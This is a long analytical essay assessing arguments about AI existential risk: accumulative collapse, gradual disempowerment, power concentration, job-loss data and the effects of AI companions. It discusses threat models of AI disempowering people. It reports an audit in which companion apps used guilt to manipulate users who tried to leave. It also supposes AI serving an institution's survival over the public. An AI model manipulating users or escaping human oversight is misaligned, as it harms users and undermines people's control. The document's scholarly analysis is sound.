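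History offers some support for the idea that a modest shock can do great damage to a society already under strain. *From Regions to the World* (Davies 2024) describes Europe in the early fourteenth century, when the population had grown close to the limit of what its farmland could feed. Grain yields were falling and landlords were demanding more from their peasants. The summer of 1315 was unusually cold and wet, though much less extreme than the weather after the volcanic eruption of 536. Because Europe had no spare capacity, the bad summer set off the worst famine in more than two centuries and a crisis that included the Black Death and lasted until about the 1450s.

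In a more recent case, on August 14, 2003, several power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees. A software bug had disabled the alarms in a control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Most had it back within about two days. The grid had crossed a threshold, but engineers restarted it. Thresholds explain why a collapse can be sudden, but showing that a collapse is permanent takes a further argument.

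Kasirzadeh cites a 2010 mathematical model by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, in which networks that depend on each other are more fragile than they would be separately. But a failure in one system doesn't always spread to others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss the same model and caution that applying it to real infrastructure requires evidence about how the systems are actually connected and what safeguards they have. Backup generators, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures are meant to stop failures from spreading, but they can fail together if they all rely on the same communications network.

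### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. She assumes the figures for the story, and the scenario is not a forecast.

By 2040, AI agents manage much of industry and home life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Propaganda generators tailor their messages to each person and adjust them based on that person's reactions. Fabricated evidence is so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible. People can't be sure that a message from someone they know is genuine. Criminals hack household devices to steal identities, and they link the devices into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories with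 little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching. Police and officials single people out using AI profiles that nobody can properly challenge. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Governments have proposed a universal basic income, but corporations resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with competing digital currencies and separate technical standards.

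Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order because people no longer trust one another. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making serious errors in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

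The scenario shows convincingly how harms could make one another worse. A blackout would do less damage in a country with steady markets and a government that people believed. But two of the harms in the scenario are large. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a historic disaster even for a healthy society, and amateur laboratories that can design deadlier pathogens would be a catastrophic risk by themselves. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock should be enough to cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, but her example doesn't test that claim.

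The story also stops early, when recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. She doesn't describe what would prevent the survivors, or their descendants a thousand years later, from rebuilding.

### Would a global collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a collapse in one region could quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one place and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

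The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, since it reached nearly every country and killed millions of people. But world economic output was above its pre-pandemic level by 2021, so the pandemic is poor evidence that such disruption would last.

An equation from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to separate the two issues. In simplified notation,

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

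where E is an existential outcome and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause. Q is the probability that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids every permanent loss: people survive, they keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, and they keep or regain a say in its future. The last term covers existential outcomes that come about without a catastrophe of this kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C has a 20% chance of happening. This route then contributes 0.2 percentage points of existential risk if Q is 99%, but 4 points, twenty times as much, if Q is 80%. Kasirzadeh replies that a local disaster could more easily become a global one than in the past, which is a reason to think P(C) is higher than history suggests, but says very little about Q.

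Davies, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, gives the best argument that wider collapses are also harder to reverse. Earlier collapses were regional. Most of the world was unaffected when the cities of the Classic Maya declined in the eighth and ninth centuries. Neighbours could also help a region recover, as Arab conquerors did when they revived the complex societies of the Middle East and Iran after the crises of the sixth century. If a single world system broke down everywhere, nobody outside it could help, and Davies thinks recovery would be unlikely.

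The breadth of a crisis is linked to its permanence, but less strongly than Davies suggests. His own history includes a global crisis, from 1914 to 1945, and the world recovered, partly because the United States was in a position to help other countries. A future crisis would probably also affect some countries less than others. People have also built civilisations without help from advanced neighbours, as when cities arose largely independently in the Near East, China and the Americas.

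Davies also argues that global integration makes total collapse less likely, because a richer and more inventive world has more ways to deal with problems. On this view, P(C) is lower than it was for isolated civilisations but 1 − Q is higher, so their product could have gone up or down.

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 154 population downturns in archaeological records from 16 regions, spanning 30,000 years. The study used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as an index of human activity, and counted a downturn whenever activity fell significantly below the expected growth path. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. In about a third of the downturns, activity dropped by more than half.

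The record suggests that these populations tended to recover slowly and only partly. In 86% of cases, activity was still below its earlier level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. In about 40%, though, it had regained at least 90% of that level. The record is a limited guide to the future because the team studied only regions with known downturns, and counts of radiocarbon dates can't show whether people kept their institutions or knowledge.

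Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them faster. If that held for AI, a run of smaller disruptions might make a society more resilient, which would count against the accumulative hypothesis. However, the region with the most frequent downturns, in South Africa, had 17 in almost 10,000 years. People there had generations to adapt, whereas the harms in the MISTER scenario accumulate within about fifteen years. The finding also suggests that a global civilisation with little experience of collapse may be bad at recovering from one.

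One obstacle to rebuilding could be a ruined environment, Ord's example in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. Another could be a shortage of fuel. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, with the help of easily accessible coal, and people have since burned much of it. Survivors would have scrap metal, books and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible, so a fuel shortage might slow them down without stopping them. Kasirzadeh could add a ruined environment to her scenario, perhaps as a result of the wars at the end, but then the environmental damage would explain why the collapse was permanent, and the social harms would explain only how the wars began.

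Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. A particular civilisation can also disappear for good without humanity losing its potential. The Classic Maya way of life never returned in its full form, but a simpler successor developed to the north in Yucatán, and millions of Maya people are alive today.

### Could anybody see it coming?

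The other objection Kasirzadeh considers is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, since nobody can manage the risk if nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions interact. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works. The story of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips is simple and elegant, she says, but leaves out most of what happens when people put AI into real institutions. She recommends monitoring many sectors for early warning signs, as financial regulators do for risks to the whole banking system, and testing the hypothesis in computer simulations.

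This explains why a warning system would be valuable but doesn't show that anyone could build one. Monitors need to know what level of damage is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later research. The comparison with finance isn't very reassuring, because most regulators missed the 2008 crisis despite having good data and long experience of bank failures.

Li and colleagues explain why slow harms are hard to detect as they happen. There may be no striking event to investigate. Causes are hard to untangle, because someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, may be using it because they were already lonely, or both. Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues argue that these difficulties call for better studies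 and are not evidence that the risk is absent.

They are right, but invisibility isn't evidence of danger either. Under the accumulative hypothesis, things can look tolerable for years before a sudden collapse, so its proponents should specify in advance what evidence would count against it, such as society repeatedly recovering fully from AI-related shocks. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider this hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but mostly because there is so little evidence about the final step of either.

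### Feedback that limits harm

Predictions of gradual collapse also depend on how people react along the way. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts such as Kasirzadeh's get this badly wrong. He makes the same criticism of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose their influence over society step by step. He says both accounts include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change whether or not it is welcome, and leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does. In his view, they therefore describe people who do nothing while their society slides towards catastrophe.

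Jedlička's most obvious counterexample is protest. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 striking Hollywood writers won contractual limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more protest, partly because the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

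The precedents are mixed, though. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the new looms spread despite the protests, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Protest can limit a harm if it moves governments or employers to act, but he notes that a suppressed uprising may strengthen the arrangements it was meant to overturn.

Law and national differences are another check on accumulating harm. The European Union has stricter AI rules than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, so it may absorb job losses with less upheaval. China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička concludes that AI will spread at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide decline improbable. Past recoveries depended on relatively undamaged neighbours, and countries that avoid the worst could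 play that role again.

But the MISTER scenario treats division between countries as a danger, because its rival blocs wage economic warfare and can't cooperate when the grids fail. Separate systems could plausibly limit the spread of a failure, but rivalry could also make a joint response harder and give each government a reason to relax its rules. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Jedlička has shown which effect is larger.

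The last check is psychological. According to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom they value become motivated to regain it, so an AI system that constantly watches and directs people might provoke resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that some people, including children who bond with robots, may instead grow attached to AI. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the technology for income or are attached to it, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

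Jedlička overstates his case when he says that these accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. The citizens in Kasirzadeh's paper resist surveillance, and she allows for temporary recoveries during the decline. She also mentions the problem of finding the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. In her account these checks weaken, but she doesn't explain why they would weaken faster than people restore them. Damage often prompts correction, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute tightened its network controls after the July incident. An accumulative catastrophe requires such corrections to become weaker as the harms get worse and more obvious, which is possible but needs an argument.

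### The "social singularity"

Jedlička adds that people may react to AI well before it does what they fear. The term "technological singularity" often refers to a threshold beyond which machine intelligence advances explosively. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting that threshold. It occurs when their responses become powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, whether or not AI ever reaches the threshold.

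The idea relies on the way beliefs about the future can help to bring it about. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Belief in a prediction can also stop it from coming true. If enough people believe that AI will soon escape human control, they may force governments to stop it. Ordinary protest or a delayed regulation wouldn't meet Jedlička's definition. Coxon's resignation post wouldn't either, despite its many readers, unless it led to action large enough to change the path of AI.

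A social singularity could be very unpleasant. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI might turn violent within or between countries, and notes that the printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and probably contributed to the religious wars that followed. The feedback that checks AI could therefore itself cause great harm. In an already fragile society, a violent backlash might even be the trigger that Kasirzadeh describes.

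Jedlička also concedes that although societies have often corrected themselves in time to escape technological traps, this doesn't guarantee that the same checks would work against "cognitively superior AI". He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from those who made it. A sufficiently advanced system might predict or steer unrest, and people could lose control permanently even while living peacefully alongside the machines.

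There are practical reasons to take the concession seriously. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to take some notice of them. AI that could do the work would weaken both kinds of leverage. The accumulative hypothesis can then explain why the checks on accumulating harm would fail, but the explanation depends on AI more capable than people, at least across much of the economy. The hypothesis was attractive because it didn't depend on such AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that dependence, and argue that people could lose their influence for good without any collapse.

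## When would economic harm from AI become existential?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument begins with AI taking over people's work, so the labour market is the obvious place to look for early signs. As of late 2026, the measurable damage is small and has fallen mostly on people trying to start a career.

### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American figures come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

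Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. The three economists found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

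Firms reduced their employment of young people mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing the ones they had, with no visible effect on base pay. The decline is mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at reproducing the "codified" knowledge that new graduates have learned from textbooks and manuals, but worse at reproducing what people learn from years of practice.

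The gap is growing, but more slowly than the headline figures suggest. Earlier versions of the study put it at 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The new figure comes from a simpler method, which gives 15% for July 2025.

It is harder to say how much of the gap AI caused. The economists say in their own summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that their figures are not causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so some of it may reflect a weak market for graduates in general. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology firms, so AI probably caused part of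 it.

AI should also affect call centres early, because chatbots can already answer many routine questions. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, about 11% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into fields such as technical support or software, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

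The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call-centre industries, seems to contradict this. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reported the industry association's figure of 1.68 million workers. That was about 60,000 more than a year earlier, according to economist JC Punongbayan's Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The column also cites two reviews from June 2026, in which Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited.

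Both sets of figures could be right. If a company closes an American call centre and moves half the jobs to Manila, the world total falls and the Philippine total rises. The Philippine count also includes back-office work unrelated to answering telephones. Growth there doesn't rule out an effect from AI, since Punongbayan points out that firms might have hired more people without it. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the country's outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, although Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious.

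### Does ordinary job loss pass the three tests?

The harm in these figures is not close to existential. They cover only young Americans in certain occupations and the workers of one industry. Unemployment deprives people of income and often a sense of purpose, and it may lead some to put off having children, but most people who lose a job still have a life worth living. The precedents for reversing unemployment are also encouraging. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and fewer than 2% were in 1944.

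A much larger loss of work could be a global catastrophe. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, and workers receive roughly half of it. If wages fell by a fifth everywhere, workers would lose over $10 trillion a year, which is around the level of damage that Bostrom and Ćirković used to define a global catastrophe. Much of that money might go to the owners of the machines, but workers would still be without it. The political reaction might be worse than the unemployment. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin calls such upheaval a "second-order" effect and says that researchers often neglect such effects.

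The recovery from the Depression is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Americans went back to work because employers, and then the army, needed them again. If AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person, employers may never need most people again, and mass unemployment could be worldwide and permanent.

Even then, a world without jobs wouldn't necessarily be a bad one. Retired people and many heirs live without paid work, and few seem to regard it as a catastrophe. The outcome depends on whether people still have an income and a say in how society is run. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the existential concern begins when people permanently lose the means to change the arrangements they live under, not whenever AI does a task that people used to do.

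### From lost jobs to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues think losing work could deprive people of those means. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gave its name to the slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

The argument starts from the leverage people have because governments and firms need them. Both need workers, and firms also need customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and accept official decisions most of the time. A government that lets its people starve or flee soon becomes poor and weak, so even selfish rulers have some reason to keep schools and hospitals open. Elections and laws matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the pressure on institutions comes from this dependence.

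AI could weaken the pressure by supplying the same things. Once software does most of the work, the government can fund itself by taxing the companies that own it, and automated police and weapons can replace people who might refuse an order. Nobody has to intend this result, because firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't, and governments that slow automation lose investment to other countries. Unlike takeover scenarios, this account doesn't require AI systems to plot against anyone.

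Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. People have always spread some terrible ideas, but a society could not survive for long if its ideas stopped people from working and feeding themselves. A movement that persuaded everyone to give up farming would end in famine within a year or so, but it could last indefinitely if machines did the farming. AI would also write many of the songs, news reports and arguments that people encounter, so harmful ideas could spread without healthy people to pass them on.

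Losses in one area then make losses in another more likely. Workers who lose their wages have less money for political campaigns and less labor to withhold in a strike. The companies that gain have more to spend on lobbying for lower taxes and looser rules, which speeds up automation. People who get most of their information and advice from AI may come to find it natural for AI to make public decisions too. By the time a large majority objects, the courts, the police and the food supply may depend on AI systems that few people understand, and a general strike would disrupt almost nothing.

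History partly supports the claim that being useful gives people political power. In 1640 Charles I recalled the English Parliament after eleven years of ruling without it, because he needed money to fight the Scots, and its members used his need to win concessions. In 1918, after a war that had depended on millions of soldiers and factory workers, Parliament gave the vote to almost all British men over 21 and to many women over 30. But many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30 and had to wait another ten years. The economy of the American South rested on the work of enslaved people, who had no vote. Usefulness seems to give people power mainly when they are free to refuse and able to organise.

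### A smaller share of a larger output

An example with invented numbers shows how people could lose income while the economy booms. Suppose AI triples a country's output but reduces workers' share of it from 60% to 15%. The amounts below are multiples of the original output.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 15% |
| Total wages | 0.60 | 0.45 |
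| Capital income | 0.40 | 2.55 |

In this example, the country becomes three times as rich, but labour's share of output falls to a quarter of what it was, so total wages fall by a quarter. Output would have to quadruple for total wages to stay the same.

Workers have lost 0.15, and the owners of capital now receive 2.55. Transferring about 6% of capital income (0.15 ÷ 2.55) would restore what the workers lost and still leave the owners with six times as much as before. Even if wages vanished completely, a transfer of 20% of capital income would replace them. Governments in rich countries already collect around a third of national output in taxes, so neither transfer would be unusually large.

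In practice, rich owners might bid up the price of land, so that the same wages bought a smaller home. The capital might also be in another country. An American company that replaces call-centre workers in Manila with software makes its profit in the United States, where the workers have no vote. The Philippine government could try to tax the service when local customers buy it, but most of the customers are abroad too.

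The country in this example can easily afford to compensate its workers, so compensation depends mainly on whether they keep the power to obtain it. AI has reduced that power too. Under a flat tax on all income, the share of government revenue that workers supply would fall from 60% to 15%. Employers would also lose less if workers went on strike or emigrated.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work. The paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide citizens with public jobs, health care and subsidies. But Saudis and Omanis cannot vote their rulers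 out. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was an established democracy before it found any, and it has remained one.

The oil states therefore suggest that a government can treat citizens generously without needing their work, but that those citizens may struggle to gain power they didn't already have. Norway isn't a complete test, since Norwegians still do most of the country's work. But it gives some support to the paper's main recommendation, which is to pass a tax on AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. A later government can repeal a tax, however, so passing one early protects people only as long as they can keep it in place.

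### Will anyone still need human work?

One can reply to Kulveit and colleagues by rejecting their premise that AI will be able to supply nearly everything institutions now get from people. If employers still need human workers, those workers keep their wages and leverage, and the rest of the argument does not follow.

The evidence so far mostly supports this reply. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in May that call-centre employment overseas was still growing fast. One possible reason is what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to provide can increase demand so much that the total effort put into it rises. The Straits Times cites research from 2025 in which AI assistance helped support workers solve 15% more customer problems per hour. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of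 problems needs about 13% fewer workers. If cheaper support leads customers to ask for 15% more of it, the company needs as many workers as before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose through previous waves of technology because human abilities are so general. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could learn to do something that no loom could do. But Kulveit and colleagues are discussing AI that could learn the new job too, perhaps sooner than the weaver. Employment figures from 2026 come from an economy where AI can't yet do most jobs, so they are good evidence against claims of a present crisis but little evidence of what would happen if AI could do them.

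In the essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes researchers who follow the argument about lost economic relevance and then retreat to a technical debate over whether machines will outcompete people at everything, "including massages". He thinks they are avoiding the implications for politics and culture, and he has a point. Human masseurs could stay in business forever without being able to force a government to negotiate. But a great deal also depends on which jobs remain, because a few thousand people who could shut down the electricity supply would have far more leverage than millions of masseurs.

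### Votes and property

Another reply is that people could keep their influence even if most human work disappears. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they have a job, and every citizen could too if the state owned shares on their behalf. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes making AI agents legally accountable through a special kind of company, relies on the political half of this reply. It says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

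*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects this almost entirely. It argues that democracies have always tolerated great inequalities of wealth and influence, and cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that American voters were "powerless against owners" even with universal suffrage. It calls the hope that present democratic institutions can keep AI companies in check "simply delusional".

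That goes too far. Voters in many countries have won pensions, minimum wages and public health care, often against the wishes of business owners. But they won most of these when workers could also strike, so it is hard to tell how much voting achieved alone.

Pensioners are probably the best evidence that votes can be enough to protect people who do little paid work. Politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut pensioners' benefits. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, who have reason to support those benefits because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone works.

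Kulveit answers that formal power can outlive real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the money is spent. Citizens could likewise go on voting while AI systems draft the laws, advise ministers and carry out decisions, until voting changes very little. The comparison with kings also weakens his argument, because the Crown resisted losing its power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. People who noticed that their votes no longer mattered might fight too, and Jedlička complains that these gradual accounts ignore such resistance. They might not win, though, especially against a state whose soldiers were machines.

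Property has a similar weakness, since it is only as secure as the government and courts that enforce it. Somebody who lives entirely on dividends or state payments can lose everything through one change in the law, while an employee who loses their savings can still earn a wage.

Kulveit calls the broader pattern a "shell game". People who are asked how anyone will live without wages answer that the state will redistribute. Asked why the state would do so, they point to democracy and shared values. Asked what will protect those values from a culture that AI increasingly produces, they may point to regulation or economic policy. Kulveit admits that each answer is reasonable by itself, but he objects that every institution in the chain is losing its dependence on people at the same time, so none can be relied on to compensate for the others.

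This is a good reason to study the economy, culture and politics together, but they won't necessarily fail together, because institutions can also support one another. Citizens who own shares can pay for newspapers and campaigns that help protect their right to vote, and their votes in turn protect their shares. Most democracies would start with all of this in place. Kulveit and colleagues have shown that decline in one area could spread to the others, but not that decline is more likely to spread than recovery.

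### Whom would the AI serve?

The remaining reply is that if engineers solve alignment, so that AI does what its owners or users intend, it could serve them better than the human officials and employees it replaced. This challenges Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that replacing people with AI makes institutions less responsive to what people want.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, takes roughly this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts much of the paper, including that culture has so far had to keep people productive. But he thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend on either misaligned AI or a small group taking power. Otherwise, people would have capable and honest advisers to invest their money and warn them that they were losing control. Presidents and chief executives have the most to lose, so they seem unlikely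 to ignore the warning.

Kulveit replies that "aligned" doesn't specify whom the AI is aligned to. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that large companies and governments will build the most capable systems, which won't be faithful representatives of individual people. By then, those institutions will have been using weaker AI for years and will have needed people less and less. An AI that served a ministry perfectly might serve its budget and survival rather than the public or even the minister.

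A warning may not be enough either. Suppose an honest AI system tells a finance minister that cutting taxes on automated firms will leave voters with less influence in twenty years. If a neighbouring country has just cut its own taxes, the minister may believe the warning and cut them anyway, because much of the problem comes from competition rather than ignorance. But governments can sometimes agree not to compete, and aligned AI might help them negotiate and check that everyone keeps the agreement, so competition doesn't prove Kulveit right.

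Some critics think *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a real danger but misdescribes it. One reader commented that the forces it describes seem more likely to concentrate power in the hands of some humans, or of plainly misaligned AI, than to disempower everyone. *Extreme power concentration* makes the related argument that if AI reliably does what its operators want, it could produce states that don't answer to their citizens and are more stable and more totalitarian than any in the past.

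This seems the more plausible outcome, since somebody will own and command the machines, and people with that much power rarely give it up by accident. It would also be easier to sustain than any past dictatorship, because a ruler with automated police and an automated economy would have little to fear from a mutiny or a strike.

It could still be an existential catastrophe. Ord and Greaves both give permanent worldwide tyranny as an example, and the billions who had lost their freedom to direct the future would gain little from a few people keeping theirs. However, a dictatorship in one country would not have the necessary reach, and people under a ruler who treated them well might lose little besides influence.

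The difference between the two outcomes matters most for prevention. Rules that stop one person or company from commanding the machines that run the police and the treasury would help against a would-be dictator. They would help much less if every government gave up control a little at a time for fear of falling behind the others.

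## Do AI companions displace human relationships?

Kulveit and colleagues fear that firms and governments will stop needing people, while critics of AI companions fear that people will no longer rely on one another for company. A companion chatbot is available at any hour and has no bad days or problems of its own to talk about. For a lonely person this can seem "profoundly appealing", according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

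The critics worry that AI companions take up time people could spend with friends and weaken their social skills. Friends sulk, disagree and expect something in return, and dealing with this teaches people to handle conflict. Someone used to a companion that always gives way may lose patience with people who don't. The lost time would be fairly easy to recover, but a generation that never learned to argue and make up might have trouble teaching its children how.

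In *AiLONE*, the business professor and podcaster Scott Galloway (2023) accused AI's inventors of "hyping the wrong catastrophe". He was less worried about a machine takeover than about loneliness, which he called an epidemic that causes more death, disease and disability than COVID-19. He cited figures that link social isolation to a 29% higher risk of heart disease and a 32% higher risk of stroke. Those figures cover isolation from any cause, so they suggest how much harm AI could do if it made people lonelier, but they aren't evidence that it does.

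In *Love Algorithmically* (2025), Galloway wrote that he shut down an AI version of himself about six hours after its launch because he feared that relationships with AI would stunt people's ability to handle conflict and form bonds in the real world. "We need people to judge us," he wrote. He also distrusts the companies that offer AI companions, which profit when users keep talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative tactics, such as guilt, on users who said goodbye. By contrast, Galloway reports that Elon Musk expects companions to strengthen real-world relationships and that Mark Zuckerberg thinks they could make up for a shortage of friends. Both men's companies offer AI companions.

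### Who uses AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from a few percent to about three-quarters, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The highest figure is from a nationally representative 2025 survey of American teenagers. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of them had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey figure of only 12% for American teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support, and over 20% for young adults. Presumably many teenagers try companions for fun without confiding in them.

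*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support at least once, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and just 5% used AI designed for companionship.

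Romantic use is rarer still. Zhang and colleagues asked users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters and other personas, to describe their relationship with its chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using the chatbots a year later, 3.6% described them as a romantic or intimate partner, 42% as a supportive companion and 41% as a tool or assistant. These people had chosen a platform that offers simulated partners, so the romantic share among all chatbot users is probably lower.

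Heavy use is harder to measure. Galloway reports that Character.AI users averaged more than 90 minutes a day in 2024, but a small number of very heavy users could account for much of that time. A statistic about "AI companion users" may therefore include both people who chatted with a character once and people who spend every evening with a simulated partner.

### Short-term relief

Talking to a companion seems to make people less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) measured participants' loneliness before and after a daily chat for a week. The average score was 36.6 before chatting and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins themselves felt caring. The researchers limit their claim to "the time scales of a day and a week" (quoted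 in the Stanford Social Innovation Review).

Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI study, calls AI companionship a "social snack" in an article from Stanford University (2026). By that analogy, it partly relieves loneliness but doesn't replace human relationships, and it may reduce people's desire for them.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a randomly paired fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. The chatbot was no more effective than the journal, but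 this is not evidence that it did harm.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known longer trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people used ChatGPT (by typing, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one) and in what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked). The March 2025 version reported small advantages for voice, but what appears to be a later abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

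The result that drew attention was that participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The regression coefficients were small: 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, −0.05 for socialising on a scale from 0 to 5, and 0.10 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result, like one from an ordinary survey, can't show that heavier use caused the differences.

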